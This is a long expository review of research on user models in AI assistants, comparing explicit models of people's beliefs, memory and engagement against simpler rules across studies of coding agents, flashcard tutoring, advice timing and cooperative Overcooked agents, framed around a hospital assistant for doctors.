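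score of a hypothesis = average over tokens of ln P(token | conversation, hypothesis)

confidence in hypothesis i = e^(scoreᵢ) / (sum of e^(score) over all hypotheses)

Suppose the person tells the robot "I had them with breakfast". If the first hypothesis scores −1.5 and the other two score −2.5 each, the robot becomes 58% confident in the first and 21% confident in each of the others.

These percentages don't come from Bayes' rule, because the system averages the tokens' log probabilities. Bayes' rule would add them to get the probability of the whole reply. If the reply had eight tokens and the hypotheses started out equally likely, adding would give the first hypothesis more than 99.9%. Averaging makes the scores far less extreme, which may be sensible, because the calculation depends on a language model's estimate of how people talk, and someone avoiding the subject might give the same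 answer. With averaging, however, 58% is a relative score and shouldn't be read as the chance that the hypothesis is true.

Xu and colleagues also let the list of hypotheses change. If the system remains very uncertain, or if a new hypothesis explains the reply better than any existing one, it adds the new hypothesis and, when the list is full, drops the least likely. This addresses the case of the doctor who opens the medication list to write a discharge letter, a goal that was not among the assistant's hypotheses. The system still has to generate the missing explanation, and so far a language model has simulated the users in its conversations.

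### Keeping beliefs separate from facts

In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) address a mistake they call perspective leakage. A language model that has read the whole story may answer as if the character had read it too. Similarly, an assistant with access to the full record may assume that the doctor knows everything in it.

UserHarness prevents this by working through the story one event at a time:

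1. It records the true state of the world.
2. It works out which part of it the person could observe.
3. It updates the person's beliefs from those observations alone, using fixed rules such as "a message changes only the beliefs of those who receive it".
4. It predicts what the person would do given their goal and beliefs.
5. It updates the world with that action and moves to the next event.

If a question involves what one person thinks another believes, the system tracks those beliefs too. It then checks each possible answer against this written history and rejects any that require the person to know something they never observed.

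Qian and colleagues tested the system on five collections of stories with questions about the characters. For one baseline, they asked the language model to organise its reasoning under the same headings (environment, observations, beliefs, goals and actions) but gave it no separate structure to maintain them. The table gives average accuracy for a strong model and a smaller one.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-14B |
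|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 72.6% | 45.9% |
| Model organises its own notes | 77.7% | 49.8% |
| UserHarness | 95.6% | 95.0% |

Writing notes improved these models only slightly, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 50.7% to 37.6%. Controlling how the notes could change produced the large gain. AutoToM, an earlier method that infers mental states by working backwards from actions, reached 82.4%.

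The "users" here are characters in short stories, and the stories contain the information needed to work out who saw what. The hospital assistant would lack some of this information. It would have a record that the doctor opened the scan, but not of whether she looked at the lower left corner. If the entry for what she observed were wrong, the rules would carry the mistake into every later belief.

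### A written model of a programmer

Coding agents, which use a language model to edit and run software for a programmer, provide a more realistic test. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent dedicated to modelling the programmer. The second agent keeps full records of past sessions, a written analysis of each session and a profile of the programmer's preferences and working style. When an instruction is vague, the coding agent can consult the second agent, which reads the profile, searches the older records if necessary and suggests what the programmer probably wants. The second agent updates the profile after each session.

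To test the system, the researchers turned 500 known software problems into vague requests. GPT-5 simulated the programmers, using 15 profiles drawn from 453 real sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the system solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the same agent without a user model. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) The difference was smaller on another set of vague requests with no history to learn from, 63.4% compared with 51.9%.

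A third version could search the old sessions but had no separate agent to interpret them. By Wahlster's standard, it had a record of the user but not a user model. It did worse than the pair with every language model tested. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 14.4% of the problems, fewer than the 18.7% solved without any history. These results support the view that an assistant has to draw conclusions from what it stores.

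But the written model may not account for all of the nearly 42-point gain. In a preliminary test on 100 problems, a single agent that handled both the coding and the user modelling solved only 27%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on giving the user modelling to a separate agent, so that the coding agent can focus on the code. The simulated programmers could also see the full problem description and hints, but some would answer only one question and might refuse to continue if the agent asked too many. The tests checked whether the code worked, not whether it followed the programmer's preferences. Part of the gain may have come from learning how to get information out of a particular simulated user.

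Zhou and colleagues then gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% after changes. This shows that real users found the suggestions reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that, without a control group, the study doesn't show whether the developers worked faster or better. Some accepted suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function, are good advice for almost any programmer, so a fixed rule could have made them.

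The user model was cheap compared with the coding. Running it on Claude Sonnet 4 added about $0.17 to a session that cost $1.08. Running it on the much smaller GPT-5 nano cost $0.02, and the two models together still solved 38% of a sample of 100 problems.

### Written while training, absent in use

An assistant doesn't need to keep a written model of the user after learning from it. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions of mental states to produce training examples, but doesn't give those descriptions to the finished assistant.

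At every turn, a simulator updates a written description of an invented user's goals, concerns, mood and trust in the assistant. One language model uses this description to write the user's next message. Another, called the Oracle, uses it to write a well-informed reply. The assistant in training is given only the conversation and learns to produce the Oracle's reply. If the user is worried about money but hasn't said so, the assistant has to learn which signs in the conversation would justify suggesting a cheaper option.

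The researchers trained three small open models this way and compared each with the same model before this training. Scores rose by 27 to 41 percentage points on PrefEval, which tests whether answers respect a user's preferences. Results for reasoning about beliefs were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B gained 13 points on a test of predicting what a character believes, but OLMo-3-7B got worse on both tasks from the same collection of stories.

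Comparing a model before and after training can't show how much of the improvement came from the hidden mental states. The training also included thousands of extra dialogues and exercises in remembering and following preferences, which could have helped by themselves. The users in the training data were also simulated, so the assistant may have learned how a language model expresses worry about money, which real people may hide better.

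If the method works with real people, there is less reason to keep an explicit model in use. But without one, the doctor could no longer open the assistant's notes and correct a line about herself.

### Whether a capable assistant must contain a user model

There is also a theoretical argument that a good assistant must have some kind of user model. It goes back to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good-regulator theorem, which holds that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that intelligent behaviour can come from responding directly to the world, without an explicit internal representation of it.

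Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a modern version of the claim. Their agent receives a goal, observes the state of its environment and chooses actions. A goal can consist of up to n steps in sequence, and the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can see what the agent would do for different goals can work out how the environment responds to its actions. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then:

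|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their world.

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, it can aim for an outcome to occur either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent agent will pick the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice is evidence of how likely the outcome is. Repeating this with other numbers narrows down the probability.

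Several of the theorem's assumptions fit a user badly, so replacing "environment" with "user" does not by itself show that a good assistant must contain a model of the person it helps. With that replacement, P might be the probability that a doctor orders a scan after seeing that the patient's calf is swollen.

- **The agent observes the whole state of its environment.** An assistant can't observe what the doctor knows or intends, which is what a user model is mainly for.
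- **The probabilities stay the same over time.** A doctor learns, gets tired and changes how she responds to advice. Adding her knowledge and tiredness to the state would repair this assumption, but the assistant can't observe those either.
- **Every state is reachable from every other.** Once the doctor has read a result, she can't return to never having seen it.
- **The agent is good at many goals that take several steps.** A hospital assistant may have only one, to choose the most useful findings for the next decision.

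Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, we can't infer anything useful about the probabilities from its choices. An assistant that picks three findings for one decision is close to this case, while a tutor that plans a year of lessons is closer to the agents covered by the main theorem.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history of observations and actions, and argues that whatever they know about the hidden part of their situation must be contained in their memory. This setting better matches an assistant that has to infer a doctor's knowledge from her clicks, but the argument applies only if the doctor behaves like the environments in the paper's mathematics.

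Even if every assumption held, the theorem would show only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, not that the user model must be explicit or personal. That information could be spread across millions of connections in a neural network, and if all doctors respond alike, it could describe how they respond on average. Recovering it would be very laborious. Finding out whether the assistant represents the doctor as having already read the scan, for example, would require giving it a series of artificial choices for each action and each possible result.

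## Comparing user models with simpler rules

The hospital has to try both a user model and a good rule with its own doctors to learn which leads to better decisions. It can't deduce this from a theorem about what an assistant must contain, and the result will depend on how good the rule is.

### What a fair trial compares

A fair trial would test four versions of the assistant.

| Version | What the doctor sees first | What it adds to the version above |
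|---|---|---|
| No help | The ordinary record | |
| Presentation rule | The three findings that bear most on the diagnosis | A selection |
| Population model | The three findings that doctors in general most need and tend to miss | An estimate of what people know |
| Personal model | The three findings that this doctor most needs and lacks | An estimate of what this person knows |

If the personal model beats the population model, knowing about the individual is useful. Doing better only than no help would show the hospital that selecting findings is useful, which a rule can do.

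The three versions with help should choose from the same ten findings, show the same number of them and use the same wording. Otherwise a version could do better because its wording is clearer, and the designers could wrongly credit its user model. The designers should also tune the rule as carefully as the models. If they fit a model to a thousand old cases, they should use the same cases to choose the rule's ranking and cut-off.

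Simulated doctors would not be enough, because simulated users tend to share the model's assumptions, as they did in the tests of CLIPS and of the memory model in the T-shaped maze. The hospital should also measure the outcome twice, on the day and again some weeks later without the assistant, because help can improve today's diagnosis but leave the doctor less able to make the next one alone.

If each doctor tries every version, the hospital needs fewer doctors for the comparison, because it can compare each doctor's results across versions. But using one version can affect how a doctor responds to the next. A doctor who learned to ignore a version that constantly interrupted her may also ignore a better one. Where that is likely, each doctor should use only one version.

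A fifth group would isolate the benefit of personalisation. Each doctor in it would see the findings that the personal model had chosen for a different doctor working on the same case, which psychologists call a yoked control. This group would see the same mix of findings overall as the doctors who get their own selections, so if those doctors do better, the reason must be that the selections fit them.

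Many researchers compare their user model only with an assistant that always helps and one that never does. Both of these ignore the task. A user model usually takes it into account, so it can beat both just by treating hard cases differently from easy ones. Suppose the hospital's assistant could warn doctors about drug doses. Warnings on every prescription would soon annoy them, and no warnings would let dangerous errors through. A rule that warns only about drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose could beat both without knowing anything about the doctor. A user model has to beat that rule to be worth building.

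### Personalised review in a Spanish class

One of the best trials of this kind took place in a school. Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, followed 179 eighth-grade students through a semester of Spanish. The students used a flashcard program that showed an English word or short sentence and asked for the Spanish. They covered ten chapters, roughly one a week, with three sessions of 20 to 30 minutes on each. After learning new material, they spent part of each session on review, and three methods took turns to choose what they reviewed:

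- **Massed review** stayed with the current chapter. Students had mostly done this when earlier software let them choose.
- **Generic spacing** went back to the previous chapter, which left about a week between learning and review.
- **Personalised spacing** used a model called DASH to estimate how well each student remembered each item, and could choose from any chapter so far.

Generic spacing was a strong baseline. Lindsey and colleagues chose the one-week gap because, in earlier experiments and simulations, including simulations by Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, it had given close to the best recall for material that students need to remember for one to three months.

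The comparison was also fair in other respects. For each student, the program randomly assigned a third of every chapter's items to each method. All three methods gave each item about eight reviews on average, so students spent about the same effort under each. The students took one exam at the end of the semester and another 28 days later.

| Advantage of personalised review | End of semester | 28 days later |
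|---|---|---|
| Over massed review | 12.4% | 16.5% |
| Over generic spacing | 8.3% | 10.0% |

These appear to be relative gains. Average scores were between about 45% and 75%, so the 10.0% advantage is roughly five to seven percentage points. Among students who took both exams, only 22% scored higher on the generically spaced items than on the personalised ones. The effect is impressive because students spent only about a tenth of their course time on the program and also saw the same words in lessons, homework and the textbook.

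This is strong evidence that personalised spacing beat a reasonable rule, but it is less clear that personalisation was the reason. Generic spacing never went back more than one chapter, while personalised spacing could return to the first chapter in the last week. The average gap between reviews of an item was 4.7 days with personalised spacing and 1.7 days with generic spacing. Most of the advantage of personalised spacing was in the early chapters, which generic spacing had long since stopped reviewing.

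Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that reviewing old material indiscriminately would probably not help, because it takes time away from newer material. That is plausible, but they did not test a rule that divided the time between recent and older chapters. A yoked control, in which students reviewed the items that DASH chose for a classmate, would also have helped. Those students would still have returned to old chapters, but the items would not have been chosen for them personally.

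The structure of DASH also suggests that much of the useful personal information is in the student's history with each item. The model adds together the item's difficulty, the student's general ability and the student's history with that item to get the log odds of a correct answer. Ability raises or lowers the log odds equally for every item, so it would not affect which item a program chose if it always reviewed the one with the lowest predicted recall. Ability would matter if the program looked for items near a particular chance of recall.

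A much simpler program could use some of that history. In the flashcard system that Sebastian Leitner described in 1972, the gap before the next review grows each time the learner gets an item right. Lindsey and colleagues note that nobody had formally evaluated this system, or a similar one called SuperMemo, in everyday use. They suspected both could be improved, but did not include either in the trial.

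An analysis of almost 600,000 practice answers supports part of the model. DASH predicted answers better than a model of ability and difficulty that left out forgetting, and better than a model of forgetting that did not estimate ability and difficulty in the same way. Three versions of DASH with different accounts of how memory fades did about equally well. A designer who copies this approach probably needs to model forgetting as well as ability and difficulty, but may not need to settle which theory of memory is right.

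### A model that behaves like a rule

Many tutoring programs have to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. A simple rule is to move the student on after three correct answers in a row. A program that uses knowledge tracing instead estimates the student's mastery and moves them on when the estimate reaches, say, 95%. Before comparing the two methods in a classroom, it is worth working out how often they would lead to different decisions.

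The model and the three-in-a-row rule would hardly disagree with the parameter values in the earlier example (a 40% chance of prior mastery, 10% of a slip, 20% of a lucky guess and 10% of learning at each step). After three correct answers, the model puts a new student's chance of mastery at 98.9%. A long series of wrong answers lowers the estimate to about 11.4%, but three correct answers then raise it to 43.1%, 79.6% and 95.1%, so three in a row are always enough for the model.

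The model sometimes lets a student move on after only two correct answers in a row. For example, if a student gets two problems right, one wrong and two more right, the model's estimate of mastery reaches 98.5%, which is enough to move on, while the rule would require at least one more problem. The model treats the wrong answer as a probable slip, which is sensible, but a trial would need a great many students to detect the effect of one extra problem in a few cases.

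The rule goes wrong when the number of correct answers in a row it requires doesn't suit the skill. If students can guess the answer half the time, as with true-or-false questions, the same calculation requires five in a row from a new student. A designer could therefore fit a population model to data from many students, use it to set the number for each skill in advance, and then run only the simple rule in the classroom.

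Psychological theory can also improve methods that learn from data. *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes a 2019 review by Doroudi and colleagues of attempts to order lessons by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. According to that summary, the attempts had worked best when psychological theories constrained the program.

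*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes a program that follows this approach to learn when students should have access to generative AI. The program receives a large reward when a student completes a task and a small penalty for each step. Three other parts of the reward come from theories about mental load, students' awareness of their own thinking, and the benefits of struggling with a problem before getting help. General findings about people thus shape the program's goal, and the program learns when to act on them.

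### Knowing when to stay silent

If an assistant gives advice too often, users may ignore it when it matters. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) gives the example of a car that warns a driver about collisions in their own garage, where they have parked many times. The paper's assistant uses a user model to decide when to give advice.

The model has two kinds of situation, familiar and unfamiliar. In the main simulations, users without help are always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always correct, but users follow it only with probability θ, which represents their engagement with the assistant. Engagement changes with experience:

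after redundant advice: new θ = θ × (1 − η)
after useful advice, or after a mistake: new θ = θ + η × (1 − θ)

η is the speed of change, normally 0.3. If engagement is 0.8, one redundant warning lowers it to 0.56, and one useful warning raises it to 0.86. The assistant cannot see θ, so it infers θ from the user's decisions, simulates what might happen over the next few steps and chooses the action with the best expected result.

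In an illustration with 100 decisions, where the situation changed every 20 steps, users were right 91% of the time with this assistant, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. Steyvers and Mayer then varied one setting at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Setting | User model | Always advise | Never advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Users right 70% of the time in unfamiliar situations | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
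| Users right 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Situation equally likely to change or stay the same | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

When people made mistakes in familiar situations too, the user model advised all the time and so performed the same as constant advice. Its advantage was small when people needed little help or when the situation was hard to predict.

Steyvers and Mayer did not test the obvious rule of advising people only in unfamiliar situations. The user model seems to have behaved much like that rule. In ten of the twelve settings it advised about half the time, and about half the situations were unfamiliar.

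The published equations can be used to estimate how well such a rule would do. Suppose the assistant gives advice whenever the last situation was unfamiliar, and has to choose before it sees the next one (the assumption that best fits the published results). Under the default settings, users would be right about 86.0% of the time with this rule and 86.6% with the user model, so the rule would get most of the benefit without estimating anybody's engagement. If the chance of the situation changing at each step rises from 10% to 30%, the last situation becomes a poorer guide to the next, and users would be right about 80% of the time with the rule and 81.7% with the user model.

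The rule still needs some information about the user. A garage is familiar to the driver who lives there and unfamiliar to a visitor. The simulation gives the assistant this information. A real car could count how often the current driver has parked there, though that count would be a very small personal record. The hospital could similarly decide whether to show a doctor the usual dose by counting how often she has prescribed the drug.

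*A Cognitive Framework for Timely AI Communication* (Steyvers, Mayer and Ayoub, 2025), a conference abstract of the same work, also compares the model only with constant advice and no advice. The simulations involved no real people, and the simulated users followed the same equations the assistant used to predict them. The simulated users could also always tell whether they would have been right without the advice, which real people often can't. So the study gives a good reason to consider the drawbacks of redundant advice, but no evidence yet that a hospital needs to track each doctor's engagement to avoid them.

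### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested a personal model on people in *Who Should I Trust*. They proposed that users need to know how likely they are to be right themselves, as well as how confident the AI is. If the AI's confidence is 60%, a user who is right 80% of the time on similar cases should rely on their own judgement, but a user who is right half the time should follow the AI.

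Participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. They first made 20 decisions alone. The system turned each person's decisions into a set of if–then rules, which the person could edit. To estimate the person's chance of being right on a new case, it found the ten most similar cases with known answers, applied the person's rules to them, and calculated how often the rules gave the right answer, with more weight on the closest cases.

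The participants then made 20 more decisions in one of five conditions. The AI was right 70% of the time.

| Condition | People | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59 | 72.1% |
| AI's suggestion with its confidence | 59 | 72.0% |
| Suggestion with both estimates, the AI's and the person's | 59 | 75.8% |
| Person decides first whenever the model rates them above the AI | 56 | 76.7% |
| Suggestion hidden whenever the model rates the person above the AI | 56 | 75.4% |

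All three uses of the personal model scored higher than AI confidence alone, but only the version that changed the order of decisions was significantly better (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for each of the others). Its gain of 4.7 percentage points is about one more correct decision in 20, mainly because people in that group agreed with the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people who saw its confidence.

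The study didn't test a rule that always asks for the person's own decision first, though it would have been easy to include. More than half of the people in the changing-order group said deciding first made them think harder about the task. Perhaps the extra thought helped, and it mattered little which cases prompted it. Steyvers and Kumar describe studies of this rule that had mixed results, so we can't assume the rule would have matched the personal model.

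A population model would also have been easy to build. Everyone judged the same 20 cases, and 59 people did so without help. The researchers could have averaged this group's accuracy on each case and asked for the user's decision first wherever that average was higher than the AI's confidence. If this had worked equally well, users would not have needed to edit a set of rules about how they think.

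Some evidence suggests that the personal estimates contained real information. In a separate test with 30 people, Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between people's estimated and actual accuracy. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method identified which one in 76.4% of cases, compared with 66.7% for a method that trusted the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%. Part of this improvement may come from knowing which cases most people find hard.

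When the AI had low confidence but was right, people whose suggestions were hidden did worse than people who could see the AI's suggestion and confidence (p = 0.032). A hospital that uses a personal model would therefore be safer using it to adjust when a doctor sees the advice than to decide whether she sees it.

These results also help estimate how large the hospital's trial should be. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 9 points. With that much variation, a trial needs about 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 320 per group for the same chance of detecting a two-point difference. The difference between a personal model and a population model may well be nearer two points than five, so a trial with 50 or 60 doctors per group could easily miss it.

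### Timing help by what the user has in mind

A few systems try to time their help by modelling the user's memory or intentions from moment to moment. *ProMemAssist* (2025), described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), uses camera images and speech to model what the user is holding in working memory. When it has a message, it weighs the message's importance against the risk of pushing something else out of memory or interfering with it. It then speaks the message, delays it or drops it.

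In a study with people doing tasks at a table, this system was more selective about when it spoke than an assistant that relied on a prompt to a language model. This is an improvement only if the messages it held back were unhelpful. The comparison also doesn't show that the system needed a model of working memory. An assistant that followed the rule about natural breaks, by waiting until people put something down between steps, might have been just as selective without estimating what anyone remembered.

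The same survey describes Satori, which infers a person's beliefs, desires and intentions from the scene and their actions, and uses task plans to detect progress. On several user ratings, its guidance was no worse, within a set margin, than guidance written by designers and delivered by a hidden person. This is encouraging for designers because Satori could save them the work of writing guidance for each task. The result doesn't show that Satori is better than designers' guidance where that already exists.

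*MemoProAgent* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can help without being asked, gives an idea of how much timing and personal information can matter. The assistant gets a continuous video from the user's point of view and a long-term memory of the user's past, and has to decide when to speak and what to say. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded 96% of the time when the researchers gave it the relevant memory at the right moment, 38% without the right timing, and 15% without the right memory. No model exceeded 15% when it had to manage both itself.

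Every situation in *MemoProAgent* is one in which a fact from the user's past is the reason to speak, so a rule that ignored the past would fail at these tasks. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such situations occur in ordinary life, which limits what we can conclude from it. The results do suggest that an assistant for a doctor would need to do more than store the right facts about her. It would also need to bring them up in time, for example by reminding her that she wanted to recheck a patient's potassium before the patient goes home.

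### Partners in a simulated kitchen

The clearest reversal in this literature comes from Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players in a small kitchen put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They share a score, so each has to adapt to the other.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) examines whether an AI partner needs a model of how people play. Game-playing agents are usually trained by self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake lowers the score both players share. For example, an agent may choose a plan that would earn 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, and get only 1 point because the partner doesn't.

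The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of this data to train a population model, a network that copied what people did in each situation, and the other half to train a second network for testing. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning to cooperate with the population model.

Sixty people each played with one of three agents in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or with a population of other agents (p < 0.01). It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

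The reason was visible in one kitchen, where the self-play agent used only one of the two pots. It would wait for its partner to collect soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. The agent trained with the human model had learned to use both. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with the simulated player, probably because people worked out how the awkward agents behaved and adapted.

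Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the variety of situations in training, rather than the partner's resemblance to a person, explained the result. The human model behaved less predictably than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it had experienced a wider range of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the agent trained with a population of other agents should have had the same benefit and still did badly. But they allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

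Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this idea with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, without any data from human players, and saved each at three stages: a beginner, an average player and an expert. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 partners, which stayed fixed during its training. The separate training produced partners with different habits, such as which way to move round an obstacle, and the three stages gave them different levels of skill.

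In an online study, 114 people played 20 one-minute games with various agents, in random order. The agent trained with varied artificial partners scored higher than every alternative, including an agent trained with a human model, as in Carroll and colleagues' work (p < 0.001). People also preferred it as a partner. The agent trained with a human model again beat the one trained by self-play.

Training with partners of different skill levels was essential. The new agent and a simulated human player made an average of 10.6 deliveries together, but only 4.7 when the researchers left beginners and average players out of the agent's training. This explains why the population of agents in the 2019 experiment had not helped. Those agents had trained together, which tends to make partners play alike, and a designer might easily have concluded from that experiment that variety is useless.

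The human model in this comparison was trained on very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the model on half of them, whereas Carroll and colleagues had recorded about 16 per kitchen. More data might have improved the model, but it was roughly comparable to Carroll and colleagues' 2019 model, performing better in three kitchens and worse in two.

These results refute the claim that an assistant needs a model built from human data to cooperate well with people, at least in this game. They do not show that it needs no information about its partner. The winning agent had a memory of the game so far, and its training rewarded it for adjusting to each partner. It may have formed an implicit user model, such as "this partner is slow", although the researchers did not look for one. The agent was not a simple rule either, and neither experiment tested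 a hand-written rule such as "use whichever pot is free and step aside if someone is in the way".

Later studies improved on the idea of varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to have deliberately different habits. People who played Overcooked with the resulting agent scored higher on average than people who played with an expert human (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a model on simulated partners to generate varied new ones, then reintroduced human data, using a few recordings of people to make the generated partners more human.

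Variety also matters for testing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the paths that human models and real players took round the kitchen, and found that the models did not cover everything people did. An agent tested only with such a model can look good and still fail with people who play differently.

The hospital could borrow this approach by training its assistant with many simulated doctors who differ in knowledge and habits, instead of one model of the average doctor. But this is much easier in Overcooked than it would be in medicine. The agents in Overcooked are trained to maximise a known score, and a half-trained agent plays like a believable beginner. A half-trained diagnostic program would probably make mistakes that no junior doctor makes. Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games may need an unrealistic number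 of partners, and that their agents learn to cooperate on one task without learning what people want in general.

### Where the user model won, tied or lost

Each verdict below applies only to the alternative in the same row. The last column gives a simpler or fairer comparison that would test the result further.

| Comparison | Participants | Result for the user model | Still to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
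| Lindsey and colleagues: personalised review or review of the previous chapter | 179 students | Won by 10.0% after 28 days | Spaced review of all earlier chapters |
| Ma and colleagues: order of decisions set by a personal model or AI confidence alone | 115 people | Won, 76.7% to 72.0% | Always deciding first |
| Ma and colleagues: personal estimate displayed, or used to hide advice, or AI confidence alone | 174 people | Unclear, 75.8% and 75.4% to 72.0% | A population model of which cases are hard |
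| Steyvers and Mayer: timed advice or constant advice | Simulated users | Won in ten settings, sometimes by less than a point, and tied in two | The same comparison with real users |
| Steyvers and Mayer's model or advice after unfamiliar situations, calculated from their equations | Simulated users | Nearly tied, 86.6% to about 86.0% | The same comparison with real users |
| ProMemAssist or a prompted language model | People doing tasks at a table | Unclear, since it was more selective but not shown to be more useful | Speaking at natural breaks |
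| Carroll and colleagues: training with a human model or with other agents | 60 people | Won | A hand-written rule |
| Strouse and colleagues: training with a human model or with varied artificial partners | 114 people | Lost | A human model with more data |

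## Recognising when the user model is wrong

If a user model performs worse than a simple rule in the hospital's trial, the designers still have to find out why. The assistant may have too little data on each doctor, or it may be interpreting her behaviour with a false assumption. A model can also describe a doctor correctly and still make the assistant's answers worse, for example by making the assistant agree with her too readily. Collecting more data only helps with the first of these problems.

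### Too few observations of one person

Suppose the assistant has to decide whether to show a patient's kidney function when a doctor prescribes a drug. It estimates how often that doctor would look up the result herself. The average across doctors is 50%, with variance τ² between them. If the assistant uses the average for every doctor, its expected squared error is τ².

It could instead use the doctor's own average over n prescriptions. Each prescription gives a single yes or no, which varies around her true rate with variance σ², so the expected squared error is σ²/n. The two methods tie when:

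n = σ²/τ²

If τ is 0.1, most doctors look up the result for between 40% and 60% of prescriptions. For a yes-or-no outcome with roughly even chances, σ is about 0.5. Treating the doctor as average and relying on her own record then work equally well at σ²/τ² = 0.25/0.01 = 25 prescriptions. With fewer than 25, the assistant would do better to treat her as average.

But the assistant can also combine the two:

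estimate = w × her own average + (1 − w) × everyone's average

The expected squared error of this blend is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ². It is smallest when w = n/(n + σ²/τ²), which gives:

error of the blend = 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

| Prescriptions seen | Everyone's average | Her own average | Blend | Weight on her own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0083 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 50% |
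| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 80% |

The blend has a lower error than either average, however many prescriptions the assistant has seen, so a lack of data alone is not a reason to reject a personal model. The assistant can start by treating a new doctor as average and adjust as it sees more of her prescriptions.

The improvement may still not be worthwhile. After 25 prescriptions, the blend reduces the typical error from 10 percentage points to about 7, which matters only if it changes what the doctor sees.

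The blend can also do worse than everyone's average if its assumptions are false. Suppose the designers overestimate how much doctors differ and set τ to 0.3. After five prescriptions, the assistant would give the doctor's own average a weight of 64% instead of 17%. The expected error would be 0.022, more than twice the error from using everyone's average. Old data can cause a similar problem. If the doctor moves to a ward where her habits are unrelated to her previous ones, a blend based on 25 prescriptions from the old ward has an error of 0.015, compared with 0.010 for everyone's average.

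A model with too little data typically fits a doctor's past behaviour closely but predicts her next decisions badly, especially if she is new. To detect this, the designers can check whether the model predicts decisions outside its training data better than the population average does, testing doctors with few and many observations separately. If the model does worse than the average for doctors with few observations, it should give their personal data less weight. If it does worse for doctors who have recently changed jobs, it should discount older data.

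When there is no good population average to start from, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, suggest starting from competent behaviour. A network that learns to copy people usually begins with random settings, which amounts to assuming that people act at random. Yang and colleagues instead began with an agent that had already learned to play Overcooked well, then used human data to teach it how people fall short. They report that this required far less human data, but they tested it with simulated users.

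### Why a simple rule can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give a more general reason why simple rules can beat detailed models. They divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction, taken over many different samples, is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method could predict. For an individual doctor, the population average is biased but has hardly any variance. Her own average is unbiased, but blending it with the population average reduces its variance at the expense of some bias.

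Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days, because the most flexible curves had also fitted accidental ups and downs in the sample.

They report similar results for a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, the rule checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether a city has a top-division football team. If only one city has a team, the rule picks that city and ignores the other clues. Otherwise it moves on to the next clue. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted new cases better on average than multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, although regression fitted the known cases better. Take-the-best checked an average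 of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

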